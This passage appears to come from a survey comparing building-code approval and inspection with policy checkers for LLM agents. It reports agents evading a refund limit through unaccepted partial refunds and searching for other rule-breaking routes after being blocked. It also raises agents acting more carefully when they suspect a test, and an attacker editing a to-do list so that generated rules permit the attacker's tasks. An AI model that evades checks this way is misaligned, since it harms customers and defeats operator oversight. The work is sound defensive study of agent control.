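Builders often discover that a site differs from the drawings. In Massachusetts they must follow the approved documents, and the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Amended Construction Documents* requires any change to be submitted for approval before that part of the work starts. The University of Utah's *Requirements for Code Reviews During Construction* (2022) applies a similar International Building Code rule to significant changes on the university's own projects, and the City of San Diego also requires approval for changes to approved plans.

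Agents depart from their plans too. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which programming agents worked under eight variations of a plan. Periodically reminding the agent of the plan reduced departures and improved results. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so a company that approves a plan because it breaks no rules, without checking whether it will work, could make its agent perform worse.

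Whether an agent follows its plan is a separate question from whether it follows the rules. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measures whether an agent carries out the steps it announced. If the agent openly revises its plan, the evaluator judges it against the new version, and extra actions usually don't count against it. These allowances are reasonable for measuring whether the agent finishes what it started, but a compliance checker has to be stricter, because an extra action might be an unauthorised refund and nobody has approved the revised plan.

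Rules written before a task can also be wrong about the facts. In tests of Sapien, one rule named a hotel "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so the checker blocked a legitimate action. Such mistakes were fairly rare. Out of 97 short tasks, agents completed between one and five fewer tasks with Sapien than without it, depending on the model.

Sapien can also postpone part of a policy. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, nobody can write sensible rules for those tasks until the agent has read the list. The first policy therefore allows the agent only to open the page. Sapien then adds rules for the tasks on the list. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker has edited the list, the new rules will permit the attacker's tasks.

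This is close to the procedure for amending a building plan, and an airline could use the same principle. The agent could revise its plan any number of times, but the checker would examine each changed step before the agent carried it out. Nobody appears to have tested the building procedure itself on agents.

Site inspection is a less useful model. Building inspectors visit at certain stages, for instance to look at wiring before wallboard covers it. An airline could similarly stop its agent for a check before payments and cancellations, where mistakes are hard to correct. But inspectors visit only occasionally because their time is expensive, whereas software can examine every tool call. An inspector who arrives late can also have a wall opened up, while a company may have no way to recover a payment or recall an email.

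### Agents that adapt to the checker

Designers, like agents, revise their work to pass a check. If corridors must be at least 1.5 metres wide, many will be exactly 1.5 metres wide. This is usually harmless, and each revision takes an architect hours or days. An agent can try another approach within seconds and may do so hundreds of times a day.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simple example. Customers asked for refunds above an agent's limit of $500 per call, and the agent was supposed to pass each request to someone with more authority. No refund above $500 went through in 60 trials, but in nine of them the agent avoided this procedure by paying a partial refund within the limit, which the customer hadn't accepted. Preventing this would take another rule, such as one requiring the customer's acceptance or a manager's approval. The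 limit was still useful, because an agent whose refund function had no limit paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials.

Dantas and colleagues report a more worrying result, which they call the "verifier tax". In a study on the original τ-bench, a checker blocked up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept looking for other routes that also broke the rules. This was a single study of two small models, and the survey gives the finding its lowest certainty rating. *PolicyGuard* found that stronger agents often recovered from a block and finished the task.

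The result probably depends on what the agent learns from the block. In a *LedgerAgent* example, an agent tried to refund $989.70 to a customer's credit card. The checker blocked the call and explained that the money had to go back to the gift card used for the purchase. The agent told the customer, who complained but agreed, and the second attempt went through. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that has the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. According to the survey, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. Quick adaptation therefore helps when the checker gives the agent a permitted way forward.

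Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. A drawing doesn't change when a reviewer looks at it, although a builder may take more care on inspection day. If an agent is more careful during tests, its violation rate will be lower there than with real customers, so the airline should run the same checks on live traces and compare the two rates.

Another answer is to test the rules without relying on the agent's good behaviour. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, so their results don't depend on whether an agent suspected anything. They then checked whether Sapien's policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Across 949 combinations of a short task and an attack, the policies ruled out 93–95%, depending on the model, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted functions. On 212 combinations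 with longer tasks, where the attacks used functions that the task itself needed, Sapien ruled out only 65% and the list 32%.

### What makes agents easier to check

Architects can record the same slab thickness under several names, and a checker may have to calculate it from the slab's shape. A tool call has a fixed form. The function's description lists its arguments and their types, and often the type of its result. Sapien gives these descriptions to the language model that writes its policies, so a rule can refer to a specific field in a result. Bhat and colleagues found no errors when their software extracted facts from 14,600 tool calls.

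The descriptions also allow structural checks on rules. For example, Yu and colleagues' compiler removed two functions from a retail rule about listing the items to be changed, because neither function accepts a list of items.

A function with a tidy format can still be hard to use. In tests by Anand and colleagues, the τ²-bench domains had short manuals and few functions, yet they were harder for all six models than the other domains. The researchers think this is because each function is more complicated.

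Developers can also easily replay recorded conversations to see which version of a rule works best, whereas a city can't construct the same building a thousand times to compare versions. An airline can also send simulated customers to a test copy of its database as often as it likes. MANTRA grades traces without a language model, so the same trace always gets the same result.

Finally, a company can change its own policy quickly, while an unclear building regulation may stay in force for years until a legislature or code committee amends it. If the telecom policy had belonged to a real company, the owner could have changed "at most 2GB" to "exactly 2GB" the day someone noticed the problem.

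Vague rules benefit even more from this. In another test by Bhat and colleagues, the guidelines warned against "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information", without specifying which information was necessary. The resulting checks raised the agent's safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%, but they also blocked some harmless calls, and the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have done safely. The rule's owner could replace it with a list of the facts each function needs, then replay the blocked calls to check whether the harmless ones now pass.
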